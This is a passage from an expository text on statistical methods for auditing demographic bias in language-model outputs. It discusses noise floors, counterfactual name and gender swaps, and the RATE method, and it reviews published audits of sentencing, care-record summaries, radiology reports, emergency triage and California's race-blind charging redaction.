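A summary of a medical file may be accurate, polite and free of stereotypes, yet leave out the patient's complaint of chest pain. This omission can't be detected from the summary alone. Measuring omission requires a list of what the text should contain, as in the test of whether KIG's court opinions addressed every type of claim. The list has to come from the source documents. The omission is evidence of bias only if it happens more often for some patients than for others.

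Other differences, like an excess of female nurses, exist only in the aggregate, and small ones take many stories to detect. Suppose a generator makes 52% of the men in its stories managers and 48% of the women. With 100 stories about each gender, that gap could easily be chance. Four points is twice the standard error only once there are about 1,250 stories per gender. In *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots*, Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues (2024) used a language model to look for harmful stereotypes and other differences between groups of users across millions of chatbot interactions, covering 66 tasks, two genders and four races. Human annotators corroborated the model's ratings of bias.

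## Testing whether debiasing worked

To show that a person's name or gender changes what a generator writes, a researcher needs to score the texts and compare them in a way that rules out other explanations for the difference. The basic method is to change only the name or gender in an input and compare the outputs. If a debiasing method worked, the difference should be smaller for the treated model than for the untreated one on the same inputs, without a drop in quality.

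### Two names and a noise floor

Generators usually pick their words partly at random, so the same input can produce different outputs. In *Instability Floors*, Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) twice gave a medical program the same description of a patient with signs of heart damage. It recommended intensive care the first time but not the second.

One study measured the *noise floor*, which is how often a program's outputs differ when the input stays the same, by running 16 invented cases ten times each and comparing every pair of runs of the same case. The program's yes-or-no decisions differed in 8.7% of the comparisons. The rate was 2.2% for decisions about intensive care and 17.9% for whether to urge caution about controlled drugs, a decision for which the program had no criteria. Across six models, the overall rate ranged from 2.5% to 23.7%.

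Suppose a program drafts rulings in 100 loan disputes and decides in each whether to award the lender interest. An auditor runs every case three times, naming the lender Emily, then Lakisha, then Emily again.

| Comparison with the first Emily run | Decisions that changed | Interest lost | Interest gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lakisha | 18 | 10 | 8 |
| Emily again | 17 | 8 | 9 |

The last row shows that decisions changed nearly as often when the name stayed the same as when it was changed. Without that row, the name would seem to decide almost one case in five. The 10 to 8 split is also consistent with noise. If the name had no effect and each change were equally likely to go either way, a split at least that uneven would occur about 81% of the time.

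This doesn't prove that the program is fair. Let p be the probability that Emily gets interest in a given case and q the probability that Lakisha does. The chance that two runs differ is

p(1 − q) + q(1 − p) = ½[2p(1 − p) + 2q(1 − q)] + (p − q)²

The first term on the right is the average noise floor for the two names, so a real effect adds only the square of its size. If p = 0.5 and q = 0.4 in every case, the decisions differ 50% of the time, compared with 49% from noise alone, so a disadvantage of ten percentage points barely affects the number of changes.

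The direction of the changes is more informative. In 1,000 such cases, about 300 changes would go against Lakisha and 200 in her favour, a split that chance would almost never produce. With only 100 cases, the split would be about 30 to 20, which chance could easily produce. This test can also miss the effect of a name that helps in some cases and hurts in others, because the two effects cancel. Finding such effects requires running each version of each case many times.

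Long texts have no yes-or-no decision to count, so *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models* (2025) and an earlier version, *Quantifying perturbation impacts for large language models* (2024), sample many answers to both the original input and the changed one. A program measures how similar the answers to the original input are to one another and to the answers to the changed input. It then repeatedly shuffles the data between the two groups to estimate how large a difference chance would produce.

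*FairPair* (2024) divides the difference between texts about John and Jane by the generator's variability. The larger models it tested were less biased than the smaller ones in absolute terms, but more biased relative to their variability.

Setting a model's *temperature* to 0 should make it always choose the most probable next word, but this doesn't always remove the noise floor. At this setting, three of the four models that Bellibatlu and colleagues ran on their own machines gave the same decisions every time, but the decisions of a model hosted by an outside company still varied between runs. Taking the majority decision of five runs reduced the main model's noise floor by 39%. *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage* (2026) excluded one model from its bias analysis because only 3.7% of its predictions stayed the same across repeated runs.

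### When any edit changes the answer

A model that always gives the same answer to the same prompt may still change its answer when the wording changes trivially. Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, and DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer in 14.9% of them. When they instead paraphrased one sentence, it changed its answer in 14.1%. A gender swap also changes the wording, so the model may be reacting to the gender or to the wording.

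Their remedy is to compare each swap with a paraphrase that changes about the same share of the text. When they applied this to an earlier study that had found medical models sensitive to gender and writing style, only 5 of 120 tests remained significant. If each test used the usual 5% threshold, chance alone would produce about six. The method did find a clear gender bias when models guessed people's occupations from biographies, so it can detect real effects.

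A paraphrase is a good control for the size of an effect, but the direction of the changes also matters. Suppose paraphrases and gender swaps change the same number of treatment recommendations. If the paraphrases change them at random while the swaps always make them worse for women, the swaps still reveal a bias.

The order of the answer options is another arbitrary choice. In *Swap, Replicate, Read the Mass* (2026), repeating an audit with a different random shuffle changed only 0.52% of 1.19 million decisions. But reversing the order of the options changed 38% to 73% of the answers from some base models. An auditor who only repeated identical inputs would greatly underestimate how arbitrary those answers are.

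### Many tests, no gap and worse answers

An audit of several groups, tasks and models can involve dozens of tests. With 20 independent tests at the 5% threshold, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. The *Bonferroni correction* divides the threshold by the number of tests, giving 0.25% here. *Holm's method* applies this threshold only to the smallest p-value and relaxes it step by step for the larger ones, so it misses fewer real effects.

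A developer who tests debiasing hopes to find no gap, whereas most tests are designed to find one. A small test will often miss a gap that exists. If the measured gap is 1 percentage point with a margin of error of 6 points, the true gap could still be 7 points. The developer should therefore decide in advance how large a gap is acceptable, then show that the full range within the margin of error falls inside that limit. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) sets such limits and reports the smallest effect it could have detected. It also reduces noise by using the same random seed for both versions of a case.

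Answer quality needs a separate check because, as Eloundou and colleagues point out, a chatbot that never answers has no name bias. Quality should be measured for each group, since a gap can also close when the better-treated group gets worse answers. This accounted for much of the improvement that Li and colleagues' prompts produced in Claude 2.

The result may also depend on the settings used to generate text. *Beyond Model Weights* (2026) studied diffusion language models, which can fill in several words at once instead of writing strictly from left to right. In one of these models, adding a word-list penalty for bias to ordinary fine-tuning made the bias vary more across generation settings, which a test at only one setting would have missed.

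### Rewriting twice

A researcher can swap a name with a simple program, but making an answer more polite or more positive usually requires a language model to rewrite it. The model also makes unrequested changes, such as correcting typos. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) introduces a way to cancel the effect of these changes when measuring what a reward model responds to.

In one experiment, they added typos only to film reviews that start with a vowel. A reward model should care about typos but not about the first letter. GPT-4o then rewrote each review so that a review starting with a vowel no longer did, and vice versa, and rewrote the result to reverse the change. The scores for one review were:

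| Version | Starts with a vowel | Has typos | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Yes | Yes | −7.6 |
| First rewrite | No | No | −5.6 |
| Second rewrite | Yes | No | −5.6 |

Comparing the original with the first rewrite suggests that starting with a vowel costs 2 points. This is wrong, because GPT-4o also corrected the typos. RATE compares the two rewrites, both of which have correct spelling, and finds an effect of 0. For a text y that originally has the attribute, the formula is

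effect = R(rewrite(rewrite(y, without), with)) − R(rewrite(y, without))

where R is the reward model's score. For texts without the attribute, RATE first adds it and then removes it. Averaging over many texts gives the overall effect.

RATE assumes that the rewriter's unrequested changes don't depend on the direction of the rewrite, and that their effect on the score simply adds to the effect of the attribute. The first assumption is plausible for typos, which GPT-4o nearly always corrects, but less plausible for gender. If a rewriter makes every text about a woman warmer, the warmth appears in only one of the two rewrites, so RATE's estimate of the effect of gender includes the effect of warmth.

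As Reber and colleagues added more typos, the simple comparison and the single rewrite gave increasingly negative estimates of the effect of starting with a vowel, while RATE's estimate stayed near zero. This test suits RATE because rewriting corrects typos in either direction, so the errors cancel. In a second test, RATE also estimated almost no effect of length on a sentiment classifier, even when the longer reviews in the data were mostly positive.

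NCSOFT designed a reward model to correct several suspected biases of an earlier one, including a preference for long answers. According to RATE, the length bias shrank less than a simple comparison suggested, and the new model may have started to penalise complexity. Part of the earlier model's apparent length bias may have come from the evaluation data, in which longer answers also differed in other ways. RATE measures only the reward model, so it does not show how a generator trained on that model would write.

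### What a changed name stands for

A name may suggest a person's class, age and region as well as their gender and race. Some names also have associations of their own. In *Hi, my name is Martha* (2021), a chatbot often responded to a user called Prince by asking about the musician's real name. Auditors use several names per group so that one unusual name does not determine the result. *EQUITRIAGE* also replaces one Black woman's name with another, such as Keisha with Aaliyah, to measure how much the name matters when gender and race stay the same.

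*What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?* (Hu and Kohler-Hausmann, 2020) raises a deeper problem with treating sex as a cause, which more names can't solve. Causal diagrams assume *modularity*, meaning that one part of a system can be changed while the others keep working as before. In a well-known 1970s case, the University of California, Berkeley admitted 44% of male applicants to its graduate school and 35% of female ones. The gap vanished within departments. It had arisen because women more often applied to the competitive ones. The usual diagram treats department choice as a mediator and is used to estimate the effect of sex on admission with that choice held fixed.

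Hu and Kohler-Hausmann object that such patterns are part of what sex is as a social category. They compare it to being Catholic. Attending Mass and accepting the Pope's authority help make someone Catholic, so it makes little sense to ask what being Catholic causes once these practices are removed. Likewise, part of what makes sex socially important is that people see mathematics as male. On this view, it is impossible to change sex while holding everything else fixed. This is a serious objection to the direct and indirect effects that CFG separates, because calculating them requires such a change.

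Weinberger (2023), in *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Analysis of Racial Discrimination*, argues that many tests of discrimination don't require changing anyone's race. In one experiment, researchers sent employers similar résumés under different names, and the white-sounding names received 50% more callbacks. The researchers changed only the signal from which employers inferred race. Weinberger adapts an example of Kohler-Hausmann's about a society in which commoners step off the pavement for royals, who wear purple capes. Giving a commoner a cape tests whether people treat royals differently, even though it doesn't make her royal.

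In *What Is Perceived When Race Is Perceived and Why It Matters* (2024), Hu and Kohler-Hausmann respond to a similar proposal that treats the perception of race as the cause. They cite studies in which Black-sounding names also led people to assume a lower income or a criminal record. An auditor could list the same income on both résumés, but that might remove part of what people perceive when they perceive race. They accept that audits are possible but argue that the researcher must say what race is and which differences would justify different treatment.

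Measuring the effect of a signal, such as a name, is often enough to show that a text generator is using information it shouldn't. If replacing Emily with Lakisha changes who receives interest on a loan, the name is affecting the output when it should not matter, whether the program associates it with race or class. But the audit alone doesn't show which association caused the change, and a method that removes only the association with race could leave the one with class in place.

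The audit also does not resolve the objection to CFG, since CFG intervenes on sex in data about a population. *A New Paradigm for Counterfactual Reasoning in Fairness and Recourse* (2024) uses *backtracking counterfactuals*, which may resolve it. These keep the causal rules intact and describe which earlier circumstances would have had to be different, so they do not require modularity.

### Short tests and realistic use

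Many bias benchmarks use artificial tasks, such as asking whether "he" in a sentence refers to the physician or the secretary. *Bias in Language Models* (Lum, Anthis and colleagues, 2024) calls these "trick tests" and checks whether they predict bias in ordinary writing. The researchers tested three Llama 2 and four Flan-PaLM models on 40 occupations. The realistic tasks were to write a bedtime story about a child who grows up to have the occupation, a profile of a typical user of a product, and a short text for people learning English. Each model wrote 30 or 64 texts per task and occupation, and a program counted the pronouns.

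The evaluation used three measures, each averaged across occupations. If m and f are the shares of male and female texts for an occupation, *skew* is the average of m − f, and *neutrality* is the average of |m − f|. *Stereotype* is the average of the share of texts that match the occupation's usual gender minus the share that do not. These measures can disagree sharply. For example, a generator that makes every nurse a woman and every engineer a man, with equally many occupations of each kind, has a skew of 0 but the worst possible score on the other two.

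Among the three Llama models, the one with 13 billion parameters was the least biased on all three trick tests. On the realistic tasks, it was the least biased in only two of nine comparisons, while choosing one of the three at random would be right in three on average. Results also varied across the realistic tasks, so a good result for bedtime stories is weak evidence of a good result for user profiles. With only seven models, all now old, the study can't rule out a modest correlation between the trick tests and the realistic tasks, but it gives no support for choosing a model by a short test.

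Eloundou and colleagues at OpenAI took the first messages of about 1.1 million real ChatGPT conversations from late 2023 and early 2024, and had six models answer them as if the user had a different name, drawn from a pool of 350. The models received the name through ChatGPT's memory or the user's custom instructions. GPT-4o then compared pairs of answers without being told which name went with which answer, and judged whether giving one answer to a woman and the other to a man would reinforce a harmful stereotype.

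A single pair proves little here too. One user asked for project ideas for "ECE", which can mean early childhood education or electrical and computer engineering. If the model chose each meaning half the time for everyone, the woman would get education and the man engineering in 25% of pairs by chance, and the reverse would happen in another 25%. The study therefore subtracts the second rate from the first, which gives zero in this case.

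The resulting rate was below 0.1% for random English requests. It was higher for open-ended tasks, especially story writing, where it exceeded 2% for GPT-3.5 Turbo. Every other model stayed below 1% on every task. Eloundou and colleagues found no significant differences in quality between groups.

They also compared four models before and after reinforcement learning on 19 of the 66 tasks, and the rates after training were about a fifth of those before. Demir and colleagues found that reinforcement learning widened the differences between groups, so its effect probably depends on what the training rewards.

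The low rates are encouraging, but they depend on a judge from the same company as the models. In small checks, its ratings correlated with human ratings at 0.86 for gender, 0.67 for comparisons of Black and White names, and only 0.34 for Hispanic and White names. The racial results are therefore much less certain. The study also changes the name but not the request, so it can't detect whether people receive worse answers because of their dialect or the topics they ask about.

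### How bias can survive a successful test

Developers often adjust a debiasing method until it does well on a particular test. This rewards removing whatever the test measures, even if the association remains in other features of the text.

Suppose the test measures what share of characters in generated stories are managers, and after debiasing that share is 50% for both men and women. Among the managers, 80% of the men might still work in factories and 20% in nurseries, with these figures reversed for the women. The test finds no difference, but someone could still guess a manager's gender from the workplace alone and be right 80% of the time.

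A stricter test is to remove names, pronouns and anything else that may legitimately differ, then train a new classifier to tell which version of the prompt produced each text. If the classifier does better than chance on new texts, some association remains, though it may not be harmful. A result no better than chance is weaker evidence that the association is gone, because a better classifier might succeed.

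A test of debiasing must use a newly trained classifier, because a debiasing method can learn to defeat an old one, and a retrained classifier may find other cues, as it did in the human rights cases. The type of test also matters, because Demir and colleagues' next-word matching did well with fixed answers but not in free text.

Developers can guard against this by keeping some names, tasks, judges and wordings of the same request out of tuning and using them only in the final test. When Eloundou and colleagues changed "5" to "some" in the request for ECE projects, the difference between the two names disappeared, so an audit that used only the second wording would have missed it.

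## Audits of sentencing, medical advice and care records

Researchers have run counterfactual audits of this kind on criminal cases, care records and descriptions of emergency patients.

### Sentencing the same crime many times

In *LLMs on Trial*, Hu, Xue and colleagues (2025) asked 16 language models to sentence defendants in Chinese criminal cases. They started with 1,100 real cases and chose 65 features that should not affect the sentence. These include facts about people, such as the defendant's sex and wealth or the judge's age, and about the proceedings, such as whether the court broadcast the trial online. The features have 161 possible values in total, and the dataset, JudiFair, contains a version of each case for each value, or 177,100 versions. For some features, they left out crimes where the law makes the feature relevant, as a defendant's occupation can be in a bribery case.

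For each feature, they fitted the regression

ln(sentence + 1) = γ + Σ_j α_j · T_j + Σ_i β_i · C_i + ε

The sentence is in months. T_j is 1 if the version has value j of the feature, and C_i is 1 if it is a version of case i. The β terms, called *fixed effects*, absorb everything that the versions of one case share, including the severity of the crime, so α_j measures the average difference between versions of the same case. Suppose the feature is household registration, with "urban" as the reference value. If α is 0.05 for "rural", the model gives rural defendants sentences about 5% longer, or roughly 63 months instead of 60.

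The audit uses three measures:

- *Inconsistency* is the share of cases in which the sentence changes when the feature does.
- *Bias* is a systematic shift in one direction. Setting aside one reference value per feature leaves 96 values to test, and a further test asks whether more of them are significant than chance would produce.
- *Imbalanced inaccuracy* means that a model's sentences are further from the real ones for some groups than for others. If the real sentence is 150 months for everyone and a model gives men 100 and women 200, the model is biased but equally inaccurate for both.

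Hu and colleagues tested 15 of the models at temperature 0. The paper gives two averages, 15% and 18%, for the share of cases that received a different sentence when a feature changed. Without a noise floor, these figures do not show how often the changed feature was responsible.

The bias results are stronger evidence, because random changes should not all point the same way. Fourteen of the 15 models had significantly more biased values than chance would explain. At the 5% threshold, chance alone would produce about five significant values out of 96, and ten or more only about 2% of the time. That calculation assumes the tests are independent, but they are not fully independent because all values of a feature share the same reference versions. Fourteen models also showed imbalanced inaccuracy.

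Personal characteristics produced more bias than other features. The defendant's wealth had a significant effect in 10 of 13 models, while the victim's age had a significant effect in only one. Models affected by the defendant's sex generally treated women more leniently, and those affected by household registration tended to punish rural defendants more. Both patterns match earlier research on human decisions.

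The level of the court was among the features with the most bias. Higher courts usually try more serious cases, so severity confounds the relationship between court level and sentence length in the records. A model that adds months to a sentence because the case file lists a higher court may have learned this association. The crime is the same in every version of the file, so changing the court should not change the sentence.

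### Accuracy measured against biased sentences

The models' sentences differed from the real ones by an average of 64.9 months, and the average percentage error was 219%. A sentence that is too short can be off by at most 100%, so some of the models' sentences must have been more than three times as long as the real ones.

More accurate models were also more biased. Hu and colleagues suggest that models become more accurate by learning the patterns in real judgments, including the unfair ones. Suppose courts give men 100 months and women 90 for the same crimes. A model that predicts these sentences exactly has no error, while a fairer model that predicts 95 months for everyone is always off by five months. A developer who selects for accuracy would therefore choose the more biased model.

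Current models can still become both fairer and more accurate. If a model has an average error of 65 months, removing its bias towards one sex might add five months to that error, but judging the crimes better could reduce it by far more.

Another possible explanation is that the more accurate models were more consistent rather than more biased. The audit compares models by how many values have a significant effect, and an effect of a given size is easier to detect when a model's answers vary less at random. Less consistent models did have fewer significant values. Comparing the sizes of the effects would help to separate the two explanations. Copying judgments also cannot explain all the effects, because the models reacted to sexual orientation, which Chinese judgments rarely mention.

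Most of the models were small or medium-sized and did not reason before answering. The one reasoning model, from DeepSeek, did not have significantly fewer problems, and newer or larger models were no fairer. The results concern Chinese law, and the audit analyses the length of the sentence in months, not a written judgment with reasons. A model that writes the court's view could give two defendants the same sentence but describe one as remorseful and the other as calculating, and the audit would not detect the difference.

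*Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support* (2026) tested newer systems, including ChatGPT 5 and Claude Sonnet 4, on short invented cases for which human results exist. The models showed less of a halo effect, in which a good impression in one respect influences other judgments, than people did. But they had a stronger tendency than people to see victims as morally good.

### Care records with the gender swapped

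*Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care* (Rickman, 2025) tested generated prose directly, using records that social workers in a London local authority wrote about older people between 2010 and 2020. Care workers use such records to judge what help someone needs, and some authorities already use language models to summarise the records.

Rickman selected descriptions of 200 to 500 words and removed those that would not make sense with the gender changed, such as records of a mastectomy or domestic violence. Llama 3 corrected the spelling and then wrote a version of each description with the other gender. A program discarded pairs whose sentences differed in number or length. This left 617 pairs, 361 of them originally about women. Two recent models, Llama 3 (8 billion parameters) and Gemma (7 billion), and two from 2019, BART and T5, summarised both versions at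 six maximum lengths, which produced 29,616 summaries.

For each theme, Rickman counted related words in the summaries. The original pairs used these words equally often for both genders.

| | Gemma, women | Gemma, men | Llama 3, women | Llama 3, men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical health | 14,391 | 15,065 | 13,696 | 13,618 |
| Mental health | 3,351 | 3,623 | 2,930 | 2,912 |
| Physical appearance | 1,832 | 2,014 | 1,854 | 1,844 |

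Llama 3 showed no significant difference on these themes or in any individual word. Gemma used 5% more words about physical health and 8% more about mental health for men than for women. It called men "disabled" 18 times and women once, and described men as "unable" to do something 373 times, compared with 276 for women. The word "text" appeared 5,042 times in summaries about women and 2,726 times in those about men, because Gemma more often described the document instead of the woman.

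The paired summaries show why this could matter. Gemma described one 84-year-old man as having a "complex medical history, no care package and poor mobility". When the same record was about a woman, it wrote, "Despite her limitations, she is independent and able to maintain her personal care." In another pair, it listed delirium, a chest infection and Covid-19 for the man but wrote "health complications" for the woman.

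Rickman checked every summary for 54 medical terms and found only 18 that the original record did not contain. The differences therefore came mostly from Gemma leaving out the woman's illnesses, not from inventing the man's.

Sentiment scores alone would have been easy to misread, because a summary that lists more illnesses sounds more negative but makes a stronger case for help. Two sentiment classifiers rated Gemma's summaries of men as slightly more negative, which could be mistaken for bias against men. Making men's summaries more cheerful to equalise the scores would have hidden their needs too. The two classifiers' scores also barely correlated (0.09), and Rickman discarded a third classifier because it scored the original records differently when only the gender changed.

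Rickman did not measure a noise floor. The tests on themes also probably overstate the certainty of their results, because they treat every word as a separate observation even though words about illness tend to appear together in the same summary. But the same procedure found nothing in Llama 3, and the pattern in Gemma appeared again in a test with about 400 synthetic records. Nobody has tested whether care workers who read the two kinds of summary would offer different amounts of help.

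BART made a rarer kind of error when it ended one summary about a woman by noting her "unwise decisions about her care needs" but left this out of the corresponding summary about a man. It used "unwise" 12 times for women and 5 times for men. That difference is not statistically significant, but Rickman points out that even one such sentence could affect how a care worker treats the woman.

In Rickman's results, Gemma used mental health words more often for men, and BART was the model that used "emotional" mostly for women. *Sex and gender in digital mental health*, a later commentary, does not fit these results when it describes Gemma's summaries as turning women's physical problems into anxiety and emotional sensitivity. The commentary also treats the choice of model as a clinical decision, which is better supported because two models of similar size and age behaved so differently.

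### X-ray reports that describe the usual patient

Programs that write reports on medical images can leave out illnesses because most chest X-rays in the training data are normal. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Cross-Modal Causal Intervention for Medical Report Generation*, give the example of a patient with a normal heart and a pleural effusion, which is fluid around the lungs. Training reports that describe a normal heart usually also include "no effusion", so a program can learn to write that phrase whenever it recognises a normal heart, without examining the area around the lungs.

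This association is not entirely spurious. Heart failure can cause both an enlarged heart and an effusion, so a normal heart makes an effusion less likely. The error is to rely on the association when the image shows the fluid.

Chen and colleagues assume that the confounders are unobserved and use front-door adjustment, with a mediator m between the image x and the report y:

P(y | do(x)) = Σ_m P(m | x) Σ_x′ P(y | x′, m) · P(x′)

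The inner sum averages over all images x′, so the link between m and the report no longer depends on which images go with which mediator. This is valid only if the image affects the report entirely through m and the unobserved confounders do not affect m directly.

Their program, VLCI, builds its mediators from the parts of the image that attract the most attention, a coarse version of the whole image, and the vocabulary of the reports. Nothing guarantees that these mediators meet the conditions. The part of the program that writes the report also receives the image's features, so the image can influence the report without passing through the mediators. The formula may have inspired the design, but it does not show that VLCI removes confounding.

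The experiments used two public collections, IU-Xray with 3,955 reports and MIMIC-CXR with 227,835. The table gives BLEU scores for versions of the program.

| | IU-Xray | MIMIC-CXR |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | 14.8 | 10.1 |
| With the causal modules | 16.3 | 7.0 |
| With extra pretraining on images and reports | 17.0 | 10.6 |
| With both | 19.0 | 11.9 |

On the larger collection, the causal modules made the reports worse unless the program had first had the extra pretraining. BLEU also doesn't measure whether the program found the effusion. To check that, a labelling program extracts the abnormal findings from the real and generated reports. Precision rose from 33.3 with an earlier system, R2Gen, to 48.9 with VLCI, but recall rose only from 27.3 to 34.0. Recall is the more relevant measure because it falls when a report wrongly says "no effusion", and VLCI still missed about two thirds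 of the abnormal findings. A stricter test would use only X-rays that break the usual pattern, such as those with a normal heart and an effusion.

*Rethinking Radiology Report Generation via Causal Inspired Counterfactual Augmentation* (Song, 2023) uses backdoor adjustment instead. The two proposed confounders are findings that tend to appear together in images and sentences that tend to follow one another in reports. The derivation splits the adjusted probability of the next sentence into two sums, one for each confounder. Over all possible next sentences, each sum totals 1, so the adjusted probabilities total 2 when they should total 1. The formula would need at least a weight for each sum.

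A much simpler change improved reports generated from three-dimensional CT scans. *Curriculum-Driven 3D CT Report Generation via Language-Free Visual Grafting and Zone-Constrained Compression* (2026) explains that a language model can predict sentences about normal anatomy from other reports, so training on those sentences teaches it to ignore the scan. Training only on sentences about abnormal findings raised F1 from 0.304 to 0.427. The explanation is causal, but the remedy needs no adjustment formula. However, the model no longer learns to write the normal part of the report at this stage.

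*When Models Learn to Ask Why* (2026) trains a model to write out causal reasoning about an image before stating its conclusion. This training improved all four scores in a test on MIMIC-CXR. A comparison with the same amount of training on ordinary explanations would show how much of the gain came from the causal content.

### Emergency patients with different labels

In emergency medicine, audits usually examine recommendations. Mount Sinai's *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?* (2025) summarises a study by Omar, Soffer and colleagues in *Nature Medicine*. They gave nine models 1,000 emergency cases, each with 32 different patient backgrounds, and collected more than 1.7 million recommendations. The models recommended CT or MRI scans more often for high-income patients, and more often advised no further tests for low-income patients.

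*AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* reviews the same study and reports that the models more often recommended urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health assessment for patients labelled as Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+. For some LGBTQIA+ groups, the models recommended a mental health assessment about six to seven times as often as for other groups. These patterns appeared in all nine models and remained after correction for the number of statistical tests.

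*Asymmetric sociodemographic disparity in evidence-grounded clinical AI* applied this benchmark in 2026 to OpenEvidence, a system that bases its answers on medical literature and that tens of thousands of US doctors use daily. On 100 of the cases, its decisions about urgency, tests and treatment were consistent across 20 patient labels. But it recommended mental health screening three to ten times as often for many marginalised groups as for patients without a label. This may be because established rules cover the first three decisions more closely, leaving less room for the label to influence the answer.

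Published audits nearly always find some bias. *Evaluating and addressing demographic disparities in medical large language models*, a systematic review, reports that 93.7% of the 16 studies on gender found it. Studies that find no difference may be less likely to be published, so this figure is not an estimate of how many models are biased.

### When equal answers would be wrong

A demographic fact is medically relevant if it changes the probability of a disease or the effect of a treatment, given everything else known about the patient. For example, a doctor should consider pregnancy when a 30-year-old woman has abdominal pain, but a program that suggested it for a man would be wrong. Age also affects the likely causes of many symptoms. An audit that counted every such difference as bias would favor programs that give worse medical advice.

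Group averages are easy to misuse. A higher rate of depression in a group may justify asking a patient about mood, but it does not justify a psychiatric assessment for a broken wrist. The review of the *Nature Medicine* study reports that neither clinical reasoning nor guidelines supported the differences the study found. Some supposed facts about groups are also false. *EQUITRIAGE* cites a study in which white medical students and trainee doctors who believed myths about Black patients' biology rated those patients' pain as lower and chose treatment less accurately.

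*EQUITRIAGE* also cites a study in which women under 50 hospitalized with a heart attack died more than twice as often as men of the same age. Biology may explain part of this real difference, and slower or weaker treatment another part. Neither explanation justifies treating a young woman's chest pain as less urgent than a man's.

The right target also depends on what the program writes. A summary of a real patient's file should report the same illnesses whatever the patient's sex. A collection of invented patients should match the real sex ratio of each disease, so it would be wrong to make half of the prostate cancer patients women. *Evaluation and Bias Analysis of Large Language Models* tested seven models on 20 diseases. Four of the models produced significantly wrong sex ratios for 18 of the diseases. The two exceptions, prostate cancer and preeclampsia (a complication of pregnancy),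 each occur in only one sex.

### Hiding the patient's identity

*EQUITRIAGE* tested ways to remove bias, whereas Rickman and Hu and colleagues only measured it. It asked five models to rate how urgently patients needed care on a five-level scale. The models used structured records from a Boston hospital, with invented patient names. One condition swapped the patient's name and gender, and another, called "blind", removed the name, gender and age.

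The ratio in the table is the number of pairs in which the woman received the less urgent rating, divided by the number in which the man did. Agreement is a weighted kappa that compares the model's ratings with those of hospital staff.

| | Ratings that changed, swap | Ratings that changed, blind | Ratio, swap | Agreement, swap | Agreement, blind |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 11.7% | 0.5% | 1.34 | 0.598 | 0.584 |
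| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 12.0% | 11.9% | 2.15 | 0.535 | 0.446 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 12.7% | 13.5% | 0.92 | 0.496 | 0.456 |
| GPT-4.1 Nano | 9.9% | 4.8% | 1.11 | 0.458 | 0.417 |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 43.8% | 63.5% | 0.92 | 0.436 | 0.208 |

The paper concludes from the first column that all five models are sensitive to gender, because every figure is above 5%, but the second column casts doubt on this for DeepSeek, Mistral and Nemotron. Once the name, gender and age are removed, the texts for the two versions of a patient should be practically identical, so any remaining changes are noise. For these three models, the blind rate is about as high as the rate with the swap, or higher, so the number of changes is not evidence of bias.

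The changes in DeepSeek's ratings still show a bias, since the woman received the less urgent rating in about 770 pairs and the man in about 360. The ratio was still 1.57 when only the word for the patient's gender changed and the name stayed the same. The same test gave a ratio of 1.00 for Gemini, so its bias appeared only when the name changed as well.

Blinding reduced DeepSeek's ratio to 1.00, but this result was nearly guaranteed because nothing was left to distinguish the two versions. Blinding also reduced agreement with hospital staff, especially for Nemotron. The most likely reason is that the blind condition removed age, which is medically relevant, along with name and gender. When *EQUITRIAGE* removed only name and gender, DeepSeek's ratio was 1.25, which the paper attributes mainly to age. Age alone cannot explain this ratio, because swapping a patient's gender does not change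 their age.

Telling the models to ignore demographics was less reliable. It reduced Gemini's ratio from 1.34 to 1.10 but hardly affected DeepSeek's, and it raised GPT-4.1 Nano's share of changed ratings from 9.9% to 38.1%. Asking the models to reason step by step lowered all five models' agreement with hospital staff. Bhansali (2025) likewise found that the effect of prompts on socioeconomic bias in clinical advice depended on the model, and that some disparities remained.

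None of these remedies separates the legitimate effects of a fact from its illegitimate ones. Causally Fair Generation is designed to do so, but it generates fictional people, and a hospital needs advice about real ones. The audits did not cover the strongest models of late 2026. *From Promising Capabilities to Pervasive Bias* (Lee, Shang and colleagues, 2026) examined bias across combinations of sex and race in emergency triage, which an audit of gender alone can miss.

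A swap audit also cannot detect a model that uses medicines or earlier illnesses that may reveal a patient's sex, because the swapped copy keeps them unchanged. Finding such clues requires hiding the patient's sex and testing whether someone can still infer it from the rest of the record.

### California's race-blind charging law

A 2022 California law requires prosecutors to base their first decision about whether to charge someone on a police report with names, skin colour and explicit mentions of race removed. The state encourages them to use AI for the redaction and requires them to validate the program, but gives only brief guidance on how. Walia, Nudell and Chohlas-Wood (2026), in *Algorithm Validation as a Policy Audit*, tested their own program, bc2, which prosecutors used on at least 119,030 cases in 2025. Half of the state's 58 counties reported using bc2, 17 used something else,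 and five said they were not complying.

The program uses GPT-4.1 to find and replace the forbidden details. Walia and colleagues had a stronger model search 1,067 redacted reports for anything it had missed, and corrected the results with human labels. Even one missed name counted as a failure, and 3.3% of the reports failed the state's requirements. The program also aims to remove places and a wider range of physical descriptions than the state requires, and 6.7% of the reports failed this stricter test. With an earlier version of the program, 30.0% had failed it, partly because that version overlooked abbreviations such as "B/M" for a Black man. The improvement may be slightly overstated, because the researchers used the same reports to find the faults and to measure the result. Prosecutors' offices reported incomplete redaction in only 0.7% of cases, which suggests that routine use does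 not reveal most failures.

A correctly redacted report can still reveal race. To measure this, Walia and colleagues had Grok 4.3 rate how strongly different kinds of information, such as clothing, housing or vehicles, suggested that the arrested person was not White. They predicted the person's recorded race from these ratings. The table gives the AUC within each county (0.5 is chance).

| Information available | AUC |
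|---|---|
| Full report | 0.821 |
| After the redaction required by law | 0.702 |
| After the wider redaction by bc2 | 0.627 |
| Only the county, the alleged offence and the report's basic structure | 0.529 |

A prosecutor always knows the county and the alleged offence, so 0.529 is the realistic minimum. Measured from that minimum, the wider redaction removed 43% of the signal that remains after the legally required redaction. About a third of the original signal was left. These figures assume perfect redaction, because the researchers removed the ratings for the hidden information from the prediction instead of rating the redacted reports again.

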